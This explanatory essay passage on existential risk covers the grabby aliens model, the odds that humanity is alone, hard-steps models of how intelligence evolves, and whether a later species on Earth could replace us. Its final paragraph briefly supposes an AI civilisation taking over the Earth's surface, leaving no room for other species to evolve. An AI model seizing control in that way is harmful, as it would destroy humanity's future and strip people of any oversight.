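Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about what happens when two civilisations meet. They might fight or keep a peaceful border. We could do very little to make a meeting less likely. A civilisation that will reach us in a billion years may already have set out, and hiding would not protect us from one that is expanding in every direction. If one meeting in ten were fatal, a civilisation that was certain to have one would have at most a 90% chance of survival, even if it eliminated every other risk. The meeting would be a step risk, but living beside a powerful neighbour afterwards would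 be a state risk, which humanity could reduce only with the neighbour's cooperation.

One possible response is to become stronger before meeting aliens. In a discussion paper on AI, existential risk and grabby aliens, the economist Wim Naudé lists faster AI development as a precaution. The dates in the grabby aliens model give little reason to hurry. Waiting a century would carry roughly a one-in-19-million chance of meeting aliens in the meantime, which is a small risk to accept if the delay made AI even slightly safer.

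The dates depend on several doubtful assumptions. If planets around small, long-lived stars cannot support advanced life, our early arrival needs much less explanation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that such planets are at least 10,000 times less suitable than the Earth. In that case humanity might still be among the earliest 10% or so of civilisations, but this could easily be chance. The model also assumes that evolving intelligence takes several very unlikely steps, which Mills and colleagues dispute. Nobody has observed a grabby civilisation.

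The same model suggests that finding a quiet civilisation, one that has not spread, would be bad news. Assuming that grabby civilisations start out quiet, Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect our galaxy to have contained even one other quiet civilisation only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations become grabby. A signal from such a civilisation in our galaxy would suggest that our own chance of spreading was tiny. Some quiet civilisations may prefer to stay at home, but others probably die out or lose the ability to leave.

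### What our extinction would cost

If no other intelligent life exists, everything that intelligent life might ever do depends on us. Jim Rutt writes in the online essay *The Silent Sky and the Test Ahead*, "We may be the only chance the universe has to come to life." If there are others, they might eventually settle the galaxies that our descendants would have reached. The loss to the distant future from our extinction would then be only the difference between our civilisation and theirs.

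The possibility of intelligent life elsewhere offers limited comfort, because we may well be alone. If any other civilisation would make the future as good as we would, which is a generous assumption, our extinction would matter to the distant future only if there were no others. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 39% to 85%, so the expected loss would be at least 39% of what it would be if we knew we were alone. This calculation leaves out civilisations that have yet to appear. We also have no idea whether aliens would create anything we would recognise as good. The people who died would lose just as much whether or not other civilisations existed.

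Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, an alien civilisation would not make up for losing ours, but a later species on Earth might. If crows or octopuses eventually built a flourishing civilisation, human extinction might not count as an existential catastrophe.

### A later species on Earth

The chance of such a successor depends on how hard it was for us to evolve. Intelligence took about four billion years to appear. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that complex life has another 0.8 to 1.3 billion years before the Sun grows too bright for it. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter found it odd that evolution took roughly as long as a star lasts, since the two processes are unrelated. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a planet has, so most planets never produce it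 and the rare ones that do tend to produce it late.

In the model that grew out of this argument, evolution must complete n "hard steps", each of which takes longer on average than the time available. The chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. On planets where evolution completes every step, the habitable time remaining averages the whole habitable period divided by n + 1. Hanson and colleagues take the Earth's habitable period as 5.4 billion years, with 1.1 billion left, which suggests about four hard steps.

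Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used dates from the fossil record to estimate how difficult the steps to intelligent life are. They began by assuming that the average time a step takes was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude, up to ten billion billion years. For a model with three steps (the origin of life, complex cells and intelligence), they ended with a probability of over 99% that a planet like the Earth has less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence.

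The fossils alone cannot establish this. We would find the same record whether a step took a trillion years on average or a trillion trillion, because we can only look back from a planet where it happened in time. The result therefore depends heavily on the upper limit assumed for a step's average time. If that limit were about 40 billion years, there would be a 10% probability that the Earth's chance of producing intelligence was better than one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low limit unrealistic.

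Mills and colleagues propose that there may be no hard steps. Animals, people and fires all need oxygen, and the air has contained enough for people to live in for only about the last 9% of the Earth's history. Intelligence may have come late because the planet took so long to develop the right conditions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a version of this idea by assuming the last steps were impossible until oxygen levels rose. Even then, they found a probability of over 60% that the chance of intelligence was below one in a trillion. Mills and colleagues present their proposal as a testable alternative to the hard steps, not as a disproof of them.

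They are more optimistic that another intelligent species could succeed us. An evolutionary step may look unique because the first species to take it stopped others from following. Humans may have "pulled up the ladder" in this way, perhaps by driving the Neanderthals to extinction. Crows use tools and solve problems, and octopuses evolved intelligence independently of us. If we have been keeping other species out of our place in nature, our extinction might give one of them a chance to fill it.

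Even if there are hard steps, evolution would have to repeat only the last one if other animals survived us. That is the step from animals to a species that can build a civilisation. If it takes 500 million years on average, the chance of its happening again within a billion years is about 86%. If it takes 10 billion years on average, the chance is about 10%, and if it takes a trillion, about 0.1%.

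The harder it is for intelligence to evolve, the better our chances of survival probably are, but the more would be lost if we went extinct. If it is extremely hard, the Great Filter is probably behind us, but nobody is likely to replace us. If it is easy, others may carry on after us, but the lack of any sign of them suggests that something usually stops civilisations at our stage or later.

A successor would also have to survive its own inventions. Suppose each intelligent species has a 10% chance of lasting, and a new one takes 100 million years to evolve after the previous one dies out. The Earth would have time for about ten more, and the chance that at least one lasted would be 65%. If each took 500 million years, there would be time for two, and the chance would be 19%.

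These successors would protect intelligent life much as separate settlements do, but they would be separated by time instead of distance. Like settlements, they could also all fail from the same cause. A pathogen that killed only humans would leave other animals free to evolve, but an AI civilisation that took over the Earth's surface might not. And if our chance of lasting were low because every technological species eventually discovers the same fatal invention, later species would be no more likely to last than we are.
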